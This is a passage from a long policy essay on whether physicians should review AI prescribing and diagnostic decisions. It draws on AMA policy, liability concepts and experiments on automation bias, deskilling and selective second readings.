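Software could ask the patient about facts such as her eyesight and living arrangements. Lawton and colleagues themselves describe a more advanced system that would discuss the difficulties of insulin with the patient and then report to the clinician, much as a colleague would. Weighing a distant risk against daily injections is different because it depends on what she values, but that choice belongs to her, not her doctor.

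This premise mainly supports a conversation before the decision, with someone who listens and can explain the options. It gives little support to a queue in which a physician approves orders for patients they have never spoken to, because that physician has no more information about the patients' wishes than the system has.

### Cases the system was not built for

In its August framework, the AMA expects physicians to step in when technology fails an individual patient. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to the AMA's section for private practice, reprints existing AMA policy on who is competent to do this. The policy calls for a "qualified human", defined as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. This requirement makes sense, since someone who cannot read a heart tracing will not notice when software misreads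 one.

Some mismatches are obvious to anyone who sees the patient. Lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, so a doctor who sees that a patient is pregnant would stop the renewal even if the system had not screened for pregnancy. Other mismatches can't be detected from a single case. Lawton and colleagues imagine that the insulin system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. A clinician treating one of those patients would see an ordinary recommendation, so the hospital or an auditor would have to find the problem by comparing results across many patients.

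The premise also depends on doctors keeping the skill they need to correct an AI, which they may lose if they spend years mostly approving its work. The AMA's framework makes preserving "independent clinical expertise" one of the profession's duties, but doesn't specify how. A hospital could have its physicians handle some renewals without the AI, though it would then save less time than it had hoped.

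### A person to trust and to name

The AMA's framework calls trust the foundation of medical practice and puts it first among the five responsibilities. Whyte was blunter in an interview with Axios. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and answered, "I don't think so" (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

He chose an example that favours his side. Someone with chest pain is frightened and needs an examination, and possibly an urgent procedure, but a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets on a Sunday might be happy to deal with software. Patients' trust in AI could also grow as they get used to it.

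However patients feel about machines, a named person is useful because the family can ask that person what happened after a death. But the name is of little use if the person knows nothing about the decision. In the later phases of Utah's plan, most orders would carry the name of a physician who had not reviewed them. A patient who reads a doctor's name on the label may trust the prescription because they wrongly assume that a doctor checked it.

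### If the AI made fewer errors

An opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that AI is, or soon will be, better than doctors at much of their work. Its authors include Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser. Owens reports that they think generative AI already matches or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect superior autonomous systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, and warn that keeping people in the loop may make outcomes worse.

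Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". That does not answer the article, because diagnosis, prescribing and the management of chronic disease take up much of a family doctor's day. A stronger reply would be that several of the premises do not depend on who makes fewer errors:

| Premise | Would a more accurate AI weaken it? |
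|---|---|
| Someone to discipline | No. Someone still has to answer for the errors that remain |
| Loyalty to one patient | No. An accurate system can still favour its owner |
| Wishes and circumstances | In part. Software can ask about both, but accuracy cannot determine what a patient should value |
| Cases outside the system's design | Yes, if the system recognises such cases better than its reviewers do |
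| A person to trust and to name | In part. Patients may come to trust the AI, but a family may still want a person to explain a death |

Simple arithmetic shows why accuracy matters so much to the fourth premise. Let *e* be the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overrule. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review reduces harm only when

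*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and reviewers correct half of them. Review then reduces total errors as long as reviewers wrongly overrule fewer than 50 of the 9,900 correct decisions. If the AI improves to 10 errors and reviewers still correct half, they prevent only 5, so they would have to wrongly overrule fewer than 5 of the 9,990 correct decisions, or about 1 in 2,000. As the AI improves, reviewers can more easily make the results worse. Researchers have measured how often reviewers miss the AI's errors and how often they overrule its correct decisions.

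If review did increase errors, its defenders would have to argue that answerability, loyalty and trust are worth some additional injuries. Those injuries would be hard to justify where a hospital could get the same benefits another way, such as by naming a physician who controls the service and meets the families of injured patients. The case for having a professional review each decision would remain strongest where patients need help working out what they want.

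The AMA's October framework accepts part of this reasoning, since it lets AI systems earn clinical authority through evidence.

### The clinician as a liability sink

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Like the crumple zone that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people in a car, this person protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots stalled the plane. Many people who described the crash blamed the pilots and gave less attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

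Lawton and colleagues see a similar danger in medicine and call it a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. With a system like AI Clinician, the doctor can accept or replace a recommendation without seeing how the system reached it, yet may be legally accountable for following it. Reaching a decision before consulting the AI helps only when the two conclusions match. When they differ, the clinician still has to choose between them and may face malpractice liability either way.

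They compare the physician to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. In many Tesla collisions, the system gave up control less than one second before the first impact, so the driver was formally in charge again but had no time to do anything. A physician with a few seconds for each renewal is in a similar position, but has at least some chance to refuse.

Errors can harm clinicians psychologically as well as legally. Doctors and nurses involved in a serious error often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and some experience depression, post-traumatic stress or suicidal thoughts. Lawton and colleagues point out that learning from the error can help clinicians cope, but that this is difficult when nobody understands why the AI made its recommendation.

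This objection is decisive against giving clinicians authority in name only, but it does not show that they should have less authority. Lawton and colleagues want to give them more. In one of their alternative designs, the diabetes system would predict blood results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment without recommending any, and the patient and clinician would decide together. The clinician would still be liable, but for a decision they understood and had helped make themselves.

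Predictions can also influence decisions. If the screen shows a heart attack risk of 14 percent without insulin and 11 percent with it, many clinicians will read that as a recommendation. Showing both risks still helps the 82-year-old patient, who can decide that a reduction of three percentage points is not worth daily injections. The main drawback is that discussing the risks with a patient takes much longer than approving a recommendation, so the design suits the start of a treatment better than a routine renewal.

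Another response is to move liability away from the clinician. The policy that Tyroch reprints would make developers of autonomous AI responsible for harm caused directly by the system's failures. It would also protect physicians from liability for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. This is fair to a doctor who could not have discovered a hidden fault. But it is in tension with the first premise, because the AMA wants physicians to decide partly because they answer for their decisions. The two positions are compatible if the physician answers for the judgement and the developer for the tool, but these responsibilities are hard to separate when the physician simply accepted the tool's recommendation.

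### Expecting to answer for the AI's actions

Many clinicians already expect to be in this position. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered AI that could plan and carry out several steps of clinical or administrative work by itself.

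Both physicians and nurses expected to remain responsible for tasks they handed over to the AI. One physician imagined facing a patient after the AI had made a bad decision and concluded, "So I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" A nurse pointed out that the patient would bring the problem to the staff, who would have to deal with it even if they had not made the decision. Physicians spoke more about accountability for bad outcomes, while nurses spoke more about having to spot a wrong action and intervene.

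They also doubted that automation would save as much work as its promoters expect. Staff would spend less time on documentation and scheduling but more time checking what the system had done, which Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload". One nurse worried about never being "fully 'done'", because the system would keep running in the background after the shift ended. Others were more hopeful and saw supervising AI as a new professional role or as a way to spend more time with patients.

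Most participants were talking about systems they did not yet use, so the study records expectations rather than experience. They had volunteered, and the researchers gave each a short description of agentic AI beforehand. The twenty-five interviews cannot establish how common these views are or whom a German court would hold liable, but they do show how the liability sink could affect care before any lawsuit. A nurse who expects to take the blame may check everything twice and lose the time the AI was supposed to save. Another may stop checking because the system "usually works", as one participant warned.

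### Where no clinician is available

A rule that requires a professional's approval can also deprive people of care. The clearest example in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, which has one of the world's highest rates of the disease. Health workers there use software called CAD4TB to look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Its main selling point is that it works where radiologists are scarce, and it can run in remote places without internet access or a trained reader.

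CAD4TB was far from perfect in an early Tanzanian study, with an AUROC of 0.84 for distinguishing confirmed tuberculosis cases from people without the disease. But in a district with no radiologist, there may be nobody else to read the X-rays, and requiring a radiologist to approve every result would then stop the screening.

Brown and Yamoah object that patients don't know software has read their X-ray and cannot ask for a person to check the result. They do not use the example to argue against human review. They propose that developers and health services tell patients in plain language that software is being used, and that a patient or clinician should always be able to have a person review the output before anyone acts on it. They consider this a basic safety requirement even where staff are scarce, but leave its feasibility to future research.

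Reviewing the software's results only when patients ask takes far fewer staff than reviewing all of them. If a mobile clinic screens 2,000 people a month and 100 ask for a second opinion, a remote radiologist has 100 images to read instead of 2,000. But the patients in most danger have the least reason to ask. If the software clears someone who has tuberculosis, they go home untreated and possibly infectious, whereas a false alarm leads to further tests that may correct the mistake. A better plan would also have a person read the negative results that were close to the cut-off and a random sample of the rest.

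Defenders of clinician authority can accept all this and still hold their position for places that have clinicians. The AMA's policy already allows a "few exceptions" to having a qualified human involved. Its definition of a qualified human is a bigger obstacle to access, because it includes only licensed physicians. Nurse practitioners can prescribe in every American state, though many states require a physician's involvement. Under the AMA's definition, a nurse practitioner who renews lisinopril prescriptions every day would not qualify to review an AI's renewals.

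### Whose interests the rule serves

That definition also supports the charge that doctors are protecting their income. Tyroch's resolution lists Doctronic, the Cicero Institute's model legislation and the Healthy Technology Act among its reasons for concern. It would have the AMA draft model laws barring AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Another model law would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Private practices would have a lot to lose if patients could get the same services from software, and the resolution makes no exception for places without enough doctors.

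The AMA's August framework is less protective. Its stated objective is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and the AMA expects other professionals, patients and technology to take over some of the work. But the framework gives physicians a central role in deciding which tasks those will be.

A financial motive does not make the premise about unusual cases false, but it is a reason to look closely at the parts of a proposal that benefit doctors without a matching benefit to patients. Requiring a competent reviewer for a risky prescription is still justified after that scrutiny. However, the AMA's policy does not provide the evidence needed to justify requiring a physician when a nurse practitioner or pharmacist could do the job as well.

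### When the authority is real

Mache and colleagues warn hospitals against settling for a nominal "human in the loop". They say the person needs meaningful authority, competence and opportunities to intervene. Their warning and the problems that Lawton and colleagues describe suggest four conditions a hospital could check: time, information, competence and freedom to refuse.

The reviewer needs enough time to assess the case before the order takes effect. The AMA's policy also calls for a physician's judgement to enter earlier in a patient's care when the potential harm is greater. For a new insulin prescription, that would mean the physician talks to the patient before the AI has narrowed the choice to one treatment. For a stable patient's renewal, a check at the end could be enough, provided the reviewer can hold the order while looking into a problem.

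The reviewer needs information about both the patient and the system. For lisinopril, that includes the latest potassium result, or at least a clear notice that none is available, and a way to contact the patient. The reviewer also needs to know which groups of patients the system performs badly for. Without knowing this, the clinician in the insulin example has no reason to doubt a recommendation that looks ordinary.

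A competent reviewer can do the task without the AI and knows how the AI tends to fail. One nurse in the German study predicted that, without training and involvement, staff would either reject the system or trust it blindly.

Physicians' freedom to refuse is harder to provide than to promise. The AMA opposes penalties for physicians who don't use AI while standards are still unsettled, and opposes making its use a condition of payment or a licence. A hospital can discourage refusals in subtler ways, such as requiring a written justification for each rejection but none for an approval, or setting a target of 40 renewals an hour. Physicians also need a safe alternative when they refuse. If a physician rejects a lisinopril renewal because there is no potassium result, someone must be able to arrange a blood test that day and decide what the patient should take in the meantime. Otherwise the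 physician has to choose between a risky renewal and leaving the patient without treatment.

All four conditions have to hold. A skilled physician with the full record can do little in five seconds, and having ten minutes doesn't help if the physician would lose a bonus for refusing. A hospital could test its arrangement by adding invented renewal requests to the queue, some with a potassium level of 6.4 in the linked record. If physicians routinely approve those, their final authority has no practical effect, and the hospital should answer for its renewals as if the AI were working alone.

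## What experiments show about human review of AI decisions

A hospital can test its physicians' review of AI decisions by adding invented prescription renewals to their queue and counting how many dangerous ones they catch. Researchers have run similar tests with several hundred clinicians, mostly using written cases. They have also compared clinicians who use AI with AI working alone. The most important measures in these experiments are how often reviewers correct the AI's errors and how often they overrule it when it is right.

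### When review reduces errors

As before, *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overrule. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose reviewers correct half of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 1 in 100 of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 4 percent of the time, review cuts the error rate to 2.96 percent. If the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the same review raises the error rate to 1.49 percent. Review makes no difference when the AI's error rate equals *f*/(*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors that reviewers correct and *f* is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. In this example, that rate is just under 2 percent.

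The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. An unnecessary refusal of lisinopril usually means a delay, while a renewal for someone with a potassium level of 6.4 can kill. If an AI error does *w* times as much harm as a reviewer's error, review is worthwhile when

*w* × *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, *w* has to be only about 2 for review to be worthwhile. A hospital could therefore reasonably keep reviewing lisinopril renewals even if its physicians added more errors than they removed. Such a review would be harder to defend for an acne cream, where a wrong approval and a wrong refusal do similar damage.

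We can work out *c* and *f* from the counts in one recent experiment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with the textbook passages, guidelines or case reports it cited, and could change their own answer.

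CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians' final answers were right in 608, or 82.6 percent. When CORA was wrong, the physicians still reached the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, so *c* was about 34 percent. When CORA was right, they reached a wrong answer in 67 of 644 cases, so *f* was about 10 percent. At those rates, a physician's review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24 percent of the time.

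Most of the damage came from physicians trusting the AI too little. In 61 of the 67 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and stayed wrong after they saw CORA's correct one. Physicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing incorrect advice only 17 times.

The physicians scored 70.8 percent before they saw CORA's answers and 82.6 percent afterward. A clinic should consider that improvement when deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool. But CORA scored 87.5 percent on its own, so a state deciding whether to let the AI act alone should consider that the physicians scored lower than CORA even after seeing its answers.

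The version of CORA in this test ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is not one of the strongest models. When it ran on GPT-5, the system answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly. If physicians reviewed that version with the same *c* and *f*, they would raise its error rate from 7 percent to about 14 percent. They might trust a better system more, though, which would lower both *c* and *f*.

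### Telling physicians that they are responsible

Defenders of professional authority expect physicians to check a decision more carefully when they have to answer for it. Liu and Wu (2026) tested a mild version of this idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the results of the 96 who passed attention checks.

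The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they first gave their own diagnosis, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise theirs. Three of the groups read a statement on how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw a matching prompt before giving their final diagnosis.

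| Group | Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No allocation | 59.2% |
| Full | The physician bears all of it | 59.6% |
| Equal | The physician and the developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Dynamic | A reminder appears when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Physicians who bore full responsibility did no better than the control group. Those who shared it equally seemed to do worse, although the difference could be due to chance. Their confidence was also a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Only the reminders at moments of disagreement clearly improved performance, by 12.5 percentage points.

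This is weak evidence against relying on liability to make physicians careful. Each group had only 24 people, so the results are compatible with full responsibility raising or lowering accuracy by up to 9 points. Nobody in the experiment could lose a licence or face a lawsuit, and a statement on a screen is a poor substitute for either. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians in the equal group may have relaxed because someone else shared the blame, but the researchers did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

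The reminders may have worked simply because they made physicians look again. If so, a hospital could use them without changing who is liable. Liu and Wu warn that physicians might start to ignore the reminders after seeing them for months.

A more basic limit is that the reminder never appeared when the physician and the AI agreed, and the physician went straight on to the next patient. Prompts that appear only when the two disagree cannot catch a mistake that both make for the same reason, such as a missing potassium result.

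### Following wrong advice

Automation bias raises the error rate by lowering *c*, because reviewers accept errors they would have avoided on their own. In a 2023 mammogram experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

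Training in the weaknesses of AI does not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

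Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may have been larger.

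But the trial had no group without AI. A physician who ignored the flawed advice would still have scored lower than one who received good advice, for lack of help. So some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts in pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope, estimated what share of the cells in a sample belonged to a tumour and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 were right and 38 were wrong, so consulting this AI slightly increased the number of errors. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

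*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a much more accurate system, whose output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 cases, about a tenth of those where the AI was wrong, pathologists adopted an error that harmed their diagnosis. That total was small mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. Diagnoses improved more often than they worsened.

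Showing reviewers the AI's reasons is a common remedy, and the federal exemption for clinical software depends on it. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was right and physicians had been wrong, they adopted the correct answer in 77 percent of cases where a source appeared to support it and 34 percent where none did. But when CORA was wrong and physicians had been right, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 2 of 25 without.

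The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the sources, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may also have been harder. Still, a citation seems to persuade physicians whether or not the answer is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The right to inspect the AI's reasons is therefore not enough to make review effective.

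### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers can catch errors only if they can still do the task, so *c* might fall after years of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with 685 patients in which these systems raised the share of examinations where doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

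In 2025, researchers in Poland reported how often experienced doctors found adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. This drop of about a fifth would be a serious loss if AI caused it, but the study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

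| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance without AI had changed significantly by the end of the study. Three of the experienced doctors found fewer growths than before, and three found more.

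The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured how well they did without it for others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking growths, a habit doctors could plausibly unlearn.

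This is only partly reassuring for a hospital that plans to use AI permanently. Its doctors would be more like the Polish ones, and the hospital would need their skill if the system failed. The Norwegian trial also had little data on some of the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Spotting a growth on a video is also a different skill from noticing that a patient's drugs no longer suit them. Neither study shows whether physicians who approve renewals for years become worse at prescribing.

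### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues was an early sign that a doctor with AI does not automatically do better than either would alone. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

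Results for physicians with AI have improved since then. In a later trial by Goh's group, summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about treatment and care than those without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

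AI systems have moved further ahead of individual doctors. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as it works through a case. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

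The hard cases are unfair in one way to general physicians, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and the study did not include teams of specialists. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and the gap there is still 33 points. Another study in *Science* used the records of real emergency patients. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases and physicians did so in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That part of the study had 76 cases, so the gap is about nine patients.

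| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Microsoft, very hard cases | 36% | Not measured | 83% |
| Microsoft, typical emergency cases | 47% | Not measured | 80% |
| Emergency patients' records | 55% | Not measured | 67% |

The scores come from different tasks and scoring methods, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The empty middle column matters for policy because a system that beats doctors working alone might also make those doctors much better. The Microsoft figures cannot show whether doctors using the system would match it.

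Doctors are still sometimes right when the AI is wrong. In the dermatology study, the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right in 692 of the 736 decisions. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have scored 94 percent, well above CORA's 87.5 percent. The physicians scored 82.6 percent because they often believed the wrong one. When a doctor disagrees with a more accurate system, the system is usually right, but the doctor needs to recognise the exceptions, and a good review process would help them do so.

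### What written cases leave out

Written cases and examination questions already include the facts needed to answer them. The fatal lisinopril renewal went wrong because a fact was missing, and an AI that excels at examination questions may still fail to notice such a gap. MAI-DxO's test was more realistic because it had to request its evidence, but in a simulation the requested information is always available.

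Written cases also leave out information that doctors have in practice. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is swollen with fluid, frightened or confused, and may have known the patient for years. Experiments that use only text therefore probably underestimate how often a doctor at the bedside would catch an AI's error.

Reviewers probably also look better in the Pakistani trial than they would in practice, because errors were much more common there. Half of the recommendations that one group saw contained errors. At the careful hospital, the renewal system makes a serious error once in 10,000 renewals, so a physician who reviews 10,000 a year would see about one a year. People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the bags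 contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. A physician who has approved several thousand harmless renewals in a row may do worse than that.

Experiments of an hour or two also leave out interruptions, tiredness and the pressure to clear a queue. They usually end with a diagnosis, so they do not show whether patients would have recovered. Recovery also depends on treatment, which can be right despite a wrong diagnosis or unavailable after a correct one. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The company has not announced a start date.

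Better evidence exists for some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial of the AI system for diabetic eye disease in 900 people with diabetes. Working without a specialist, the system detected 87.2 percent of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not. Studies of real patients have also tested ways to combine AI with human judgement.

### A second reading where it matters

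The largest trial of this kind is MASAI, run within Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

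Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always better. The researchers' main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These are often cancers that the screening missed.

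*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, which AusDoc's headline presented as a 12 percent cut. But the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial established that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 percent, the margin the researchers had set in advance. AI-supported screening also detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without AI, and did not cause more false alarms among healthy women. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die of breast cancer as a result.

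The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can decide which cases need more human attention. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial does not show whether AI can do without people or how much the radiologists' reading added.

The error formula helps explain why selective review works. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 percent wrong, there are 100 errors without review. If people review every decision, correcting half of the errors and spoiling 1 percent of the correct decisions, there are 149. If the system instead refers only its 1,000 most doubtful cases, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors, the reviewers correct 30 and spoil about 9, which leaves 79. They also have ten times as long for each case if the total review time stays the same.

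This depends on the system identifying which cases are doubtful. If it referred 1,000 cases at random, they would contain only about 10 errors, and the reviewers would correct 5 of those but change 10 correct decisions to wrong ones. An AI's own confidence is a useful guide but can fail badly when information is missing, as happened in Bern, where the warning system's risk scores fell for patients without recent blood tests. For lisinopril, a rule that refers every patient with no potassium result from the past six months would be more reliable. As with the tuberculosis X-rays in Tanzania, a person should also check a random sample of the rest.

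A second reading is most useful when the second reader has not seen the first opinion. Suppose the AI misses 10 percent of cancers and a radiologist misses 20 percent. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 2 percent. If the radiologist sees the AI's result first and follows it half the time, both will miss many more. In practice, some cancers are hard for everyone to see, so the benefit is smaller than this calculation suggests. Independent readers also disagree more often, and someone has to settle those disagreements without treating every alarm as a cancer.

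### Letting the AI check the clinician

Another option is to have the AI review the clinician's decisions. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI published a study of a tool called AI Consult. It ran in the background of the electronic record while the clinician saw the patient. If it found no problem, it showed a green light and did not interrupt. A yellow light offered advice that the clinician could ignore, and a red light required the clinician to look at a warning before continuing, but the clinician still made every decision.

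The study compared clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of a sample of these visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Penda also coached its staff to respond to the tool's warnings, so a clinic that only switched on the software might gain less.

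This is more persuasive than another set of written cases, because the patients were real and the clinicians were busy. But OpenAI helped to evaluate a tool built on its own model. The raters also judged the clinicians' written records, and the AI may have improved those records more than the care. Patients whose clinicians had AI support were not significantly more likely to report feeling better.

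A clinician who forms a view before seeing the AI's output keeps practising the skill and is less likely to anchor on a wrong suggestion. However, this arrangement saves no clinician time. It suits a clinic that wants better care from its existing staff, but not a rural area with nobody to see the patient.

### Making reviewers stop and think

When a person reviews the AI's output, the design of the screen can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three AI models from different families. Physicians who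 saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

The method is cheap enough to run on every case. It works only if the other models detect the error, which they would often do when one model has misread evidence they all have. But if the evidence is incomplete, as it was for the lisinopril patient, the extra models could wrongly show the physician a green light.

A hospital could also require reviewers to give a reason when they agree with the AI, not only when they disagree. None of these medical trials tested this. The closest evidence comes from a 2021 study outside medicine, in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make nutrition choices with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed its errors less often when they had to decide before seeing its advice, wait for it, or ask for it than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation.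 They also liked these arrangements less, so busy physicians might look for ways around them.

If physicians were asked only for general reasons, they would soon be copying phrases like "clinically appropriate" from one patient's record to the next. A specific question is harder to answer without thinking. For example, a physician could be required to enter the latest potassium value and the test date before approving a lisinopril renewal. This takes a few seconds if the result is on the screen. Otherwise, the physician cannot approve the renewal until someone finds the result or orders a new test.

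## Who pays when a patient is harmed

A physician who must enter a potassium value before approving a lisinopril renewal creates a record of what they knew. If the patient is harmed anyway, lawyers will use that record to argue about who owes compensation. Malpractice law compares the physician with a reasonably careful colleague, a comparison that is harder to make when an AI system has produced its own assessment of the case.

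### The double bind

Suppose a physician approves an AI's proposal to renew lisinopril, and high potassium stops the patient's heart. A lawyer can ask why she trusted a system that had no blood results. If she had instead rejected the proposal and the patient had a stroke after two weeks without treatment, a lawyer could ask why she ignored a system that was right. In an issue brief on state policy, the AMA lists liability for the "use or non-use" of AI among its concerns.

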